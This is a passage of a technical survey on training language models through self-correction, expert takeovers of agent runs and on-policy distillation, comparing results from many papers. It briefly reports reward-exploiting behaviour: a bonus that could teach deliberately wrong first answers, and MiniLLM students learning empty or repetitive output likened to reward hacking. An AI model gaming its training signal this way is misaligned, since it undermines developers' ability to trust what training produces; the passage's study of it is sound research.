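These figures leave out a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A bonus this large could train the model to give a wrong first answer so that correcting it earns 11 points. The training algorithm reduces this risk by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus does not directly make a wrong first answer more likely.

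Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, again on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| RL on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of RL in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

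RL on single attempts gave the best first answers, but the model made them worse when asked to revise. Removing either the first stage or the bonus cut the gain from revision roughly in half, even though the data were still on-policy.

The last row comes closest to a test of the data source, since STaR trains on a filtered set of samples instead of continually fresh ones, and its final accuracy was six points lower. But STaR also imitates only successful corrections, so it never lowers the probability of spoiling a right answer, which SCoRe punishes with −10. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also made SCoRe partly off-policy by adding first attempts by the original model to the second stage, and they report substantial benefits from this when training data were limited.

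### Learning from mistakes that a program wrote

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a setting where written examples of correction teach a model very well, even though the mistakes in them are not the model's own. They trained language models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program. Each solution computes one quantity at a time, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the others it depends on.

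The program inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions and followed each one with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct continuation. On the hardest problems in one test set, a model trained without these mistakes had an accuracy of 78%. A model trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a mistake at every step reached 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second trained on fewer problems.

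The models did not simply copy the mistakes. When the training examples contained false starts at a rate of 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation, and the examples showed how to recover from a wrong one. Excluding the wrong steps from the loss made little difference.

Ye and colleagues also found that correcting a mistake is much harder than detecting one. A model trained only on flawless solutions needed very little extra training to recognize its own mistakes with 99% accuracy. But when the model returned to the previous sentence and sampled again each time the detector flagged a mistake, its accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

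Adding the skill later was also difficult. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune with less computation, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It brought no significant improvement, even with plenty of correction data, and some versions reduced accuracy. Full fine-tuning worked, but took as much computation as the original training. Pair-SFT may have done poorly partly because a short round of fine-tuning is not enough to teach correction, whether or not the mistakes are the model's own.

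Even fake mistakes helped at a low rate. Ye and colleagues made them by taking a step from later in the same solution and inserting it earlier as a false start, although the step was sometimes valid there. At a rate of 10%, fake mistakes raised average accuracy across all tests from 91.8% to 95.5%, slightly more than real mistakes did at the same rate. At 50%, they reduced accuracy to 74.6%, whereas real mistakes at that rate gave the best results of all.

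This off-policy data teaches self-correction. It was unusually well chosen, because the researchers knew which mistake the student was likely to make and could generate unlimited examples of it. Every false start in the data led to a suitable continuation, whereas in scheduled sampling the training target no longer fitted the altered text. The student's own samples are most valuable when nobody can list its mistakes in advance, as in open-ended mathematics or programming.

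### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models correct themselves within one long response, without being told to try again. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied where this habit comes from. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received identical RL training on the number game Countdown. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

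Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama seldom did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviors, then repeated the RL. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when all of Claude's solutions showed the behaviors but ended in wrong answers. When the examples were filled with placeholder text of the same length instead, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so room for longer responses was not enough.

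For this purpose, the demonstrations thus needed to contain backtracking but not correct answers. This fits the idea of coverage, since Claude's text introduced a behavior that Llama's own samples mostly lacked. Llama still needed the on-policy stage to benefit fully. During RL, it backtracked and checked its work more often, and it used two other strategies in the examples less often, setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

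Ordinary RL strengthened correction here, whereas it made Gemini stop correcting. One likely reason is that Countdown answers are hard to find without trying several combinations, so a model cannot easily succeed on its first attempt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that correction is hard to learn unless succeeding on the first attempt looks less promising on the training problems.

### An expert takes over partway through

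Mistakes have more time to accumulate when a model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. A software agent may search files, edit code and run tests for up to 80 turns before submitting a fix. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student begin such a task, then switched to a stronger expert model at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

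They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student therefore learned what the expert does in situations the student had created. DAgger has the same aim, but it never carries out the rest of the expert's plan, so there is no finished result to test.

Their larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each score is the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

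| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, with the student's turns also as targets | 31.8% |

Training on takeovers used data more efficiently than training on complete expert runs, and a mixture worked better than either alone. Later takeovers seemed slightly more useful. Training on those from the first 6 turns gave 31.0%, and training on those from turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%, a difference of eight problems.

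The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. Training the student to imitate its own turns as well, in runs that ended successfully, eliminated nearly all the benefit. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse, and a 7-billion-parameter one gained little if anything. Lauffer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to repetition. A student may read the same file in small pieces over and over and still solve an easy task, so runs with this bad habit can pass a test of the final code and end up in the training data. But the larger model got worse even though they had removed the most repetitive runs.

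### Separating the situation from the action

"On-policy" can thus refer to the situation an agent is in or to the action it takes next, and the two can come from different sources. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied them independently. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, but the teacher also saw written advice on how to approach the task. In every condition, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the current action, and the conditions differed only in who wrote the text.

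The study trained three models in four environments, including online shopping and office work. The success rates reported here are averages over all twelve combinations of model and environment. The untrained models averaged about 18%.

| | Teacher writes the current action | Student writes the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrote the history | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Student wrote the history | 77.1% | 68.9% |

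Using the student's histories raised scores by about 2 points when the teacher wrote the next action, but lowered them by nearly 6 when the student wrote it. Fully on-policy training did worst in all twelve combinations. This evidence is unusually clean because the same teacher provided the signal in the same form throughout.

Some of the harm occurs because the teacher struggles to finish a bad action that the student has begun. Gao and colleagues took histories that contained an unresolved mistake and had the teacher either write the next action from scratch or complete one that the student had started. With Qwen3-8B, 80.2% of the actions the teacher wrote from scratch were appropriate, compared with 56.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

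Training on student histories paired with teacher actions also produced the best recovery from mistakes. Gao and colleagues started every trained Qwen3-14B student from the same faulty histories, written by the untrained model. The student trained on this pairing corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. Fully on-policy data was still useful as a small part of a mixture, particularly late in training.

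Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with software agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They adapted DAgger by using a teacher model as the expert and having the teacher and student take turns at random within each run. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 29.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems the researchers could run. SFT on successful teacher runs gave 23.4%, and on-policy distillation, with the student acting alone, gave 26.2%. Training in which the teacher took over for the rest of the task gave 27.3%.

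Early in training, a weak student acting alone often gets into situations it can learn little from, and the teacher's turns keep the run productive. Li and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO, which reached only 8.2%. But GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available, so this result is weak evidence about imitation and RL in general.

### Correcting only the first mistake

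An expert does not have to finish the whole task. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the student completes an attempt, and the teacher looks for the first wrong step and replaces it. The student then continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five times. Success on the task is a check on the teacher's corrections. This method shares the name SCoRe with the one by Kumar and colleagues, but the two are unrelated.

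Lyu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher. SFT on complete teacher solutions gave the student an average score of 43.0 on eight tests of mathematics and factual research, while SFT that included corrected attempts gave 46.1. They then added RL that began just before the student's original mistake and gave partial credit for reproducing the teacher's correction. This raised the score to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Ordinary GRPO after SFT on teacher solutions reached 48.2.

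Imitating corrected attempts helped the student in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, even though most of the text was the student's own. Lauffer and colleagues had found that imitating the student's turns did harm. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues' teacher replaced the mistakes it found, whereas a takeover leaves the student's failed search in the record. The effect of training a model on its own text therefore seems to depend on whether someone has removed the errors.

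*SteerDistill* (2026) has the student write the correction too. It compares a failed attempt with a successful teacher run to find the turn at which to intervene. The teacher then gives advice, and the student retries that turn until its action has the same effect as the teacher's. In training, the student learns to take the corrected action without the advice.

### The cost of a human expert

The experts in these agent experiments were all models, and their corrections took little compute. Lyu and colleagues found that most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, which used an average of 811 tokens for a mathematics problem and 1,260 for a search task. A human expert would have to read the student's attempt, work out what went wrong and decide what to do next.

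For a rough comparison of the human time required, suppose the student makes 1,000 attempts of 40 turns each, and a person needs one minute per turn. Labeling every turn, as DAgger does, takes about 670 hours. If the person instead takes over halfway through each attempt, the work takes about 330 hours, plus the time to read what the student has done. Finding and correcting the first mistake in each attempt takes 250 hours if each one needs 15 minutes.

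Writing 1,000 complete demonstrations at the same pace would also take about 670 hours, so one round of corrections does not necessarily take more time. But a developer can use the same demonstrations to train any number of students, while corrections fit the mistakes of one student at one stage. Lauffer and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the data in several rounds. Five rounds of labeling every turn would take more than 3,300 hours, and the experts would have to be available whenever the student was ready for the next round.

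A developer using human experts would also have to pay for takeovers that produce nothing usable. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, 62.3% of takeover runs passed the tests on the first set of problems, but only 12% did on a harder set, or about one in eight.

Robotics researchers have faced this problem for longer, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for language-model agents, cites several of their methods. HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take control, so nobody has to label the stretches where the robot is doing well. LazyDAgger reduces the number of times control passes back and forth, since each switch takes the person's time and attention. ThriftyDAgger hands control to the human only in unfamiliar or risky states, and adjusts how readily it does so to keep human interventions within a set limit.

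## On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses a teacher model to score a student's complete answer in a single pass, because human experts can't correct every token the student writes. As in DAgger, the student determines which states it visits and an expert judges its choices there. Here, the expert is a model that supplies probabilities instead of a single action to copy.

### The algorithm

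Thinking Machines runs each training step as follows:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and the software records the probability the student gave to every token it chose.
2. The teacher processes each answer without writing anything, and the software records the probability the teacher gives to the same tokens at the same prefixes.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the teacher's log probability minus the student's.
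4. An RL update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The updated student then writes new answers. With q for the teacher, π for the student and s for the prefix, the score of token a is

r(a) = log q(a | s) − log π(a | s)

Its average over the tokens the student might choose is

Σ_a π(a | s) r(a) = −KL(π ‖ q)

so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL at that prefix.

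Suppose the student is solving 4 + 3 × 5, has written "4 + 3", and has only three options for the next token. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 70% | 5% | −2.64 | 37% |
| × | 25% | 90% | +1.28 | 57% |
| · | 5% | 5% | 0 | 6% |

The reverse KL is 0.70 × 2.64 − 0.25 × 1.28 = 1.53, so the average score is −1.53. The update changes each token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, by

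learning rate × π(a | s) × (r(a) − average score)

The last column uses a learning rate of 1, far larger than in practice. The dot becomes slightly more likely because its score of 0 is above average.

This calculation uses the scores of all three tokens, but the version of the method that needs the least compute scores only the token the student drew. If the student draws "=", the update lowers that token's logit without using the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. Song and Zheng point out that the other logits rise in proportion to the student's current probabilities. The logit of the multiplication sign rises five times as much as that of the dot because the student already gave it five times the probability, and the logit of a token the student almost never writes barely rises, however high its probability under the teacher.

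Other versions compare the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary or across the teacher's most likely tokens, which gives the student more information per prefix. TrOPD, a method that Song and Zheng describe, mostly scores the sampled token when the teacher assigns it about the same probability as the student does. When the teacher assigns it a much lower probability, TrOPD more often trains the student toward the teacher's most likely tokens.

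### How a wrong answer escapes the penalty

Suppose the student drew "=" and has now written "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 =". The student gives "35" a probability of 98% and the teacher gives it 97%, because 7 × 5 is 35. The score for "35" is log(0.97/0.98), or about −0.01. As in the frying-pan question, the final answer is wrong but gets almost no penalty, while the early "=" gets −2.64.

This is usually an advantage over a verifiable reward, which would give both "=" and "35" a score of 0. But the distillation score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the teacher had also given "=" a probability of 70%, that token would have scored 0 and the whole wrong solution would have received almost no penalty.

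Thinking Machines credits each token only with its own score and ignores its effect on the scores of later tokens. Counting later scores did not improve results in its tests. Ignoring them lets the student train on unfinished answers, so rollouts can be short. But training then doesn't directly discourage openings that lead to prefixes where the student will do badly.

### GKD and MiniLLM

Two papers from 2023 established the method for language models. Agarwal and colleagues called their version generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). They used T5, an older family of Google models, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 million to 800 million parameters. Averaged over student sizes, training on the student's own outputs improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on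 grade-school arithmetic. The smallest student summarized better when trained this way on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, than when trained by standard distillation on the full dataset with its summaries. Having the student write the outputs roughly doubled the computation needed to train on arithmetic.

GKD scores each prefix separately. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead minimizes the reverse KL over complete responses, so each token's score includes the scores of all later tokens. The student can then learn to avoid a line of reasoning that the teacher would carry out well but the student would not.

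In Gu and colleagues' basic version, the sum of scores favored short responses, and some students learned to write nothing. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher gives repeated phrases high probability. To fix these problems, Gu and colleagues divided later scores by the length of the remaining text and sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. With both fixes, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. It scored 14.7 without the length correction and 20.4 without the teacher mixed into the sampling. The reverse KL also fell during training in these weaker runs, so a falling loss did not guarantee better text.

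MiniLLM also reduced compounding error, using Arora and colleagues' measure. For students trained on fixed text, the excess error from accumulation kept growing as the output got longer. For students trained with MiniLLM, it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

### Qwen3 and later models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba used on-policy distillation for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family. Six student models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters first trained on text from larger Qwen3 models. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

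The Qwen team compared this second stage with RL. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student and used only mathematics and programming problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
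| The same, then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than RL with a tenth of the computation. Both methods train on answers the student generates, so the 6.8-point difference on AIME 2024 must come mainly from the training signal. The teacher's scores are more detailed than a single judgment of the final answer, and they reflect the skills of a larger model. This counts against the strong form of the claim, which predicts that changing the signal matters little when the source of the answers stays the same.

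The comparison gives less information about the effect of the data source, because the student improved from 55.0 to 74.4 after extra training and the table has no run with an equal amount of extra training on the teacher's text. The 1,800 hours also exclude the time spent training the teacher, which had gone through RL.

The Qwen team also measured how many problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. On-policy distillation raised this from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while RL left both unchanged. They take this as a sign that a teacher expands the range of solutions the student can find. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each gain is one problem.

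Developers have continued to use the method in 2026. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) cites Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-Cascade 2 models, which has multi-domain on-policy distillation in its title. Song and Zheng list DeepSeek-V4 as a representative case of the resources needed to run teachers during training.

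Training can still be unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary on-policy distillation with a variant called OPRD on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With the ordinary method, a 0.6-billion-parameter student improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and never caught up with its teacher. With OPRD, the student eventually surpassed the teacher. On AIME 2024, OPRD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10 to above 41 within 150 updates, compared with only about 25 for GRPO after the same number of updates.

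### How much compute it saves

Thinking Machines reproduced the main Qwen3 result in October 2025 and tried to add the missing comparison between on-policy distillation and more SFT. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions that QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model, had written for 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%.

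Thinking Machines estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, by extrapolating from the first 400,000 rather than training that far. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute if the SFT solutions already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher model has to generate them. Large-scale SFT has taken other 8-billion-parameter models past 70%, so SFT can reach that score. But the trend in this run might flatten before 2 million prompts, which would make the difference in compute larger, or better data might make it smaller.

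These ratios count only the compute used after the student reached 60%. Both routes need the first 400,000 prompts, and including that stage lowers the ratios to about 3.4 with existing solutions and 4.4 without. On-policy distillation therefore took little compute to finish training, and most of the total went into the off-policy stage before it.

The runs also used different teachers, so they differed in more than which model generated the text. The SFT solutions came from QwQ-32B, while the teacher for on-policy distillation was Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model Thinking Machines had planned to use. The compute estimate still assumes the larger teacher, so it overstates the compute the run used.

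### Distilling an RL-trained model back into its base

In another experiment, Thinking Machines used a teacher and student of the same size. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also used shorter rollouts and smaller batches, and Thinking Machines estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall than RL.

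Their explanation is that grading only the final answer provides a roughly fixed amount of information regardless of the answer's length, whereas scoring every token provides an amount that grows with length. RL also spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy. Distillation transfers only the final strategy after that search has succeeded, so it removes the need to learn from a sparse signal, but the strategy still has to be discovered first.

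The detailed signal also makes each prompt more useful. Thinking Machines repeated the distillation with a single problem, a limit involving cube roots. After 20 updates on a total of 5,120 attempts, the student nearly matched the teacher on AIME. By contrast, RL that repeats one problem often leads the model to memorize the answer.

Both methods in this experiment used the student's own outputs, so the speed comes from the training signal rather than the data source. In similar experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SFT on the RL-trained teacher's texts did as well as on-policy distillation. When teacher and student are this similar, a developer may get most of the saving by imitating a fixed dataset.

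### Data source and direction of the KL

Switching from SFT to on-policy distillation usually changes both the source of the training text and the direction of the KL, so either could be responsible for an improvement. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), for example, first trains a 4-billion-parameter student on 20,000 teacher solutions with forward KL and the ordinary SFT loss, then on the student's own answers to 50,000 prompts with reverse KL. MiniLLM has the same problem, because its baselines used forward KL on fixed text.

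The direction of the KL can matter a great deal at a single prefix. In the arithmetic example, forward KL would change each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's, again times the learning rate. This pushes the multiplication sign up by 0.65, close to the 0.70 from reverse KL. But if the student gave the multiplication sign only 0.1% and "=" 94.9%, forward KL would push the multiplication sign up by 0.90 and reverse KL by only 0.01. Reverse KL is weak where the student gives very little probability to a token the teacher favors, which helps explain why developers begin with SFT. Thinking Machines describes SFT as adding new tokens to what the student can write, after which reverse KL selects among them.

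Since a developer can compute either direction at any prefix, four combinations are possible.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Standard distillation | Rare in practice |
| Student's text | The basic form of GKD | The usual form of on-policy distillation |

Agarwal and colleagues tested all four, along with mixtures of the two sources and measures between the two directions. Their results were as follows.

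| Task | Effect of using student-written text | Effect of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Better for all three student sizes | Small with greedy decoding, but reverse KL was better with random sampling |
| Translation | Better | Measures between forward and reverse did best, by less for the larger student |
| Arithmetic | Usually better as its share rose above 25% | Both directions did well |
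| General instructions | Better than fixed or mixed text in the methods compared | Reverse KL was much better |

Training on student-written text helped even when the direction of the KL divergence stayed the same, so reverse KL cannot fully explain why on-policy distillation works. The best direction varied with the task and with how the student picked its tokens. On this evidence, the data source has a more consistent effect than the direction.

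But the runs also differed in how much distinct text they used. The fixed arithmetic dataset had about 5,300 solutions, and at the settings Agarwal and colleagues list, training went through it roughly 240 times. The student had already trained on the same solutions before distillation. A student that writes its own text can produce a new solution on every pass. For summarization, training went through the fixed data only about six times, and student-written text still did better, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

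The fixed texts also differed from what the teacher would write. People wrote the summaries and translations, and PaLM, a much larger Google model, wrote the arithmetic solutions. Agarwal and colleagues did compare their method with SFT on the teacher's own outputs, and SFT did worse. But SFT trains the student to copy single tokens, so the comparison changed the training signal as well as the texts. The cleanest test, which they did not run, would apply the same KL to equal amounts of fresh text from the teacher and the student.

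### Is it still imitation?

Agarwal and colleagues present GKD as imitation learning with an interactive expert, in the tradition of DAgger, and the objective supports this description. The average score is minus the reverse KL, so its maximum is zero, which the student reaches only by behaving exactly like the teacher. A student gets no credit for solving a problem the teacher would get wrong. In the arithmetic example, a teacher that reliably answered 35 would train its student to do the same.

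Gu and colleagues take the other view. They compare standard distillation to behavior cloning and derive their own method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior and then optimizes it. In their derivation, the teacher's log probability serves as the reward, and the student also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Up to an approximation in the inferred reward, the total is

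Σ_y π(y | x) [log q(y | x) − log π(y | x)] = −KL(π ‖ q)

The first term is the reward and the second is the bonus. Without the bonus, the best student would always write the teacher's most likely response. Thinking Machines likewise describes the teacher as a reward model and implements the method by changing one line of RL code. The usual RL penalty already compares the student with its starting model, so replacing that model with the teacher turns the penalty into the training signal.

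The two descriptions refer to the same formula, and the choice between them makes no practical difference for a student that can copy its teacher exactly. It matters more for a student that can't, because the highest score it can reach may involve behavior the teacher never shows. The empty and repetitive responses in MiniLLM are examples, and they resemble the way models trained with RL exploit a flawed reward. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. This is true of a value near zero, but a small student may never reach one, and in MiniLLM's runs the value fell while the text got worse.

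Developers can also use the teacher's probabilities to try to train a student that outperforms the teacher, which is hard to describe as imitation. The formula behind DPO recovers the reward that RL optimized from the log ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. A developer can then amplify that reward. If RL raised the probability of a correct method from 50% to 80%, it multiplied the odds by 4. Doubling the inferred reward multiplies the original odds by 16, which sets a target of 94%. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) develops this idea and calls it reward extrapolation. One version uses the teacher's pre-RL model as the reference.

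Agarwal and colleagues trained a student to write summaries using both the teacher's scores and a separate reward for factual consistency. The student's summaries became more consistent than those of a teacher 12 times its size. Pure distillation does not reward a student for surpassing its teacher in this way.

For a developer who prefers imitation because of the risks of optimizing a reward, how the teacher was trained matters more than whether the method is called imitation. Plain on-policy distillation adds no reward for outcomes, but it trains the student to imitate whatever the teacher does. The Qwen3 teachers had learned through RL, so their students could inherit habits produced by a reward they never received.

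## What the teacher contributes in on-policy distillation

SFT trains the student on text it would not have written. On-policy distillation moves this problem to the teacher, which has to score student rollouts that are off-policy for the teacher. As a rollout strays further from what the teacher would write, the student needs more correction, but there is less reason to trust the teacher's scores. In the theory of noisy experts, an online student learns nothing from states where the expert's feedback is random.

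If real teachers give unreliable scores on student text and students improve anyway, the improvement must come from something other than the teacher's knowledge, perhaps on-policy sampling.

### How well teachers judge student text

*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured drop. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees the correct solution. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and 200 simple mathematics problems, and measured how often the teacher's most likely next token matched the reference solution. The match rate was 80.4% with the reference solution as the prefix, and it fell steadily to 3.8% as more of the prefix was replaced with random tokens.

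Random tokens are worse than anything a student normally writes, but the match rate on real rollouts from the untrained student was only 6.5%. Part of this drop is an artifact, because a match requires the reference token at the same position, and that token may no longer fit once the student has diverged from the reference. Scheduled sampling had the same flaw. With a partly trained student, the match rate on tokens after its first departure from the reference was 20.5% when the departure came early and 82.7% when it came near the end.

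A fairer test lets the teacher finish the student's solution and checks the answer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, cut off student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points above after 16,000. Very long solutions probably come from problems on which the student is stuck, so this drop may be close to the worst case.

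### Early tokens do most of the teaching

If the teacher's scores get worse along a rollout, ignoring the later ones should do little harm. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, both Qwen3 models. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

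In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) stopped the student's output early, which also saves computation. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, and the percentages are of a maximum length of 15,360 tokens.

| Student | Full rollouts | First 25% | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 54.8 (29.7 hours) | 55.0 (10.2 hours) | 53.3 (5.3 hours) |
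| OpenMath-1.5B | 73.0 (39.6 hours) | 73.9 (10.4 hours) | 74.1 (5.2 hours) |

When Zhang, Chai and colleagues trained on one tenth of each answer at a time, some late segments left the student worse than before training, which suggests that the scores there were misleading. Late tokens might also teach little because the opening of a solution sets the approach and the rest is routine work the student can already do, but that would not explain why the student got worse. Training only on the opening can also fail. In a simulated navigation task with an obstacle, training on the first 20% of each path gave a success rate of zero, because the opening moves never showed how to get around the obstacle.

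Another remedy is to let the teacher influence the writing. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, argue that the mismatch feeds on itself. If the teacher's scores fail to discourage a bad habit, the student keeps it, and the habit fills the next batch of rollouts. They trained a separate model to write the rollouts, with next-token probabilities close to

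π(a | s)^(1−η) × q(a | s)^η, rescaled to sum to one

where π is the student and q the teacher. At η = 0 this is ordinary on-policy distillation, and at η = 1 the teacher writes everything. On eight mathematics tests, the mixture raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average from 28.5 to 35.4 and shortened its answers by 41%. A 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 1.5 points. Text that was slightly less on-policy therefore produced better students, which the strong form of the claim does not predict.

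### Wrong signs on final answers

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked whether unreliable scores do any harm. Their main student was Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode, in which it can write out long reasoning before answering, switched off. They collected one correct and one incorrect student solution to each of 500 problems and examined the teacher's scores for the tokens of the final answer. They counted a score as noise if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one.

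A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 20.4% of correct answers and positive scores to 40.8% of incorrect ones, for an overall noise rate of 30.6%. The noise rate was 34.7% for a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% for a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of incorrect ones because it assigned low probability to nearly every answer the student wrote. The sign of its score therefore carried almost no information about correctness.

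These rates overstate the teachers' mistakes. A wrong answer that follows from its prefix should score close to zero, as in the frying-pan question, and the sign of such a small score means little.

Ding and Zhang then trained one student on all rollouts, one only on rollouts with noisy answer scores, and one only on the rest. All three reached similar accuracy after a similar number of updates. However, they sorted the rollouts by the scores on a handful of answer tokens. The student trained on noisy rollouts still received the teacher's scores on all the other tokens, which may have been sound. The result therefore shows only that the scores on final answers hardly matter, and the teacher's other scores may still be important.

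### Replacing the teacher with a fixed penalty

The next experiments are stronger evidence because they removed the teacher. More than half of the 4-billion-parameter teacher's scores had a magnitude below 0.0001, mostly on tokens to which the student already assigned a probability close to 1. Training only on the student's most likely tokens had no visible effect, even with random scores. Training only on the 20% of tokens the student had rated least likely worked as well as training on all of them.

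Ding and Zhang replaced the teacher's scores on those unlikely tokens with a constant. A constant of −0.5 improved the student about as much as the teacher's scores did. With a constant of +0.2, the student's answers shrank to almost nothing and its output became garbled within 40 updates.

A short calculation helps explain the difference. If every token got the same score, the updates would cancel on average, just as they do when a student trains against its own ungraded outputs. Scoring only unlikely tokens breaks the balance. As a simplification, let T be a fixed set of unlikely tokens at prefix s, and let each get the score −c. The average update is then

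−c Σ_{a in T} π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = −c ∇ π(T | s)

where π(T | s) is the total probability of the set. Training therefore lowers the chance of drawing any unlikely token. With a positive score, the same formula raises that chance, and each update makes the text more random.

The penalty contains no information about which tokens are correct. The student in the earlier example follows "4 + 3" with "=" 70% of the time, "×" 25% and "·" 5%. If it draws the dot and gets a score of −0.5, one update with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to 76%, 22% and 2%. The probability of the mistaken equals sign rises because it was already the most likely token, whereas the teacher's scores raised the multiplication sign to 57%. A student that began with "×" at 70% would improve under the same penalty without any teacher.

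### A method without a teacher

Ding and Zhang developed the penalty into a method called On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA). It uses no teacher, reward or reference answer. The penalty depends on the entropy H at each position, which is high when the student spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly certain. Each of the 20% least likely tokens in an answer gets the score

−½ − ½ (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

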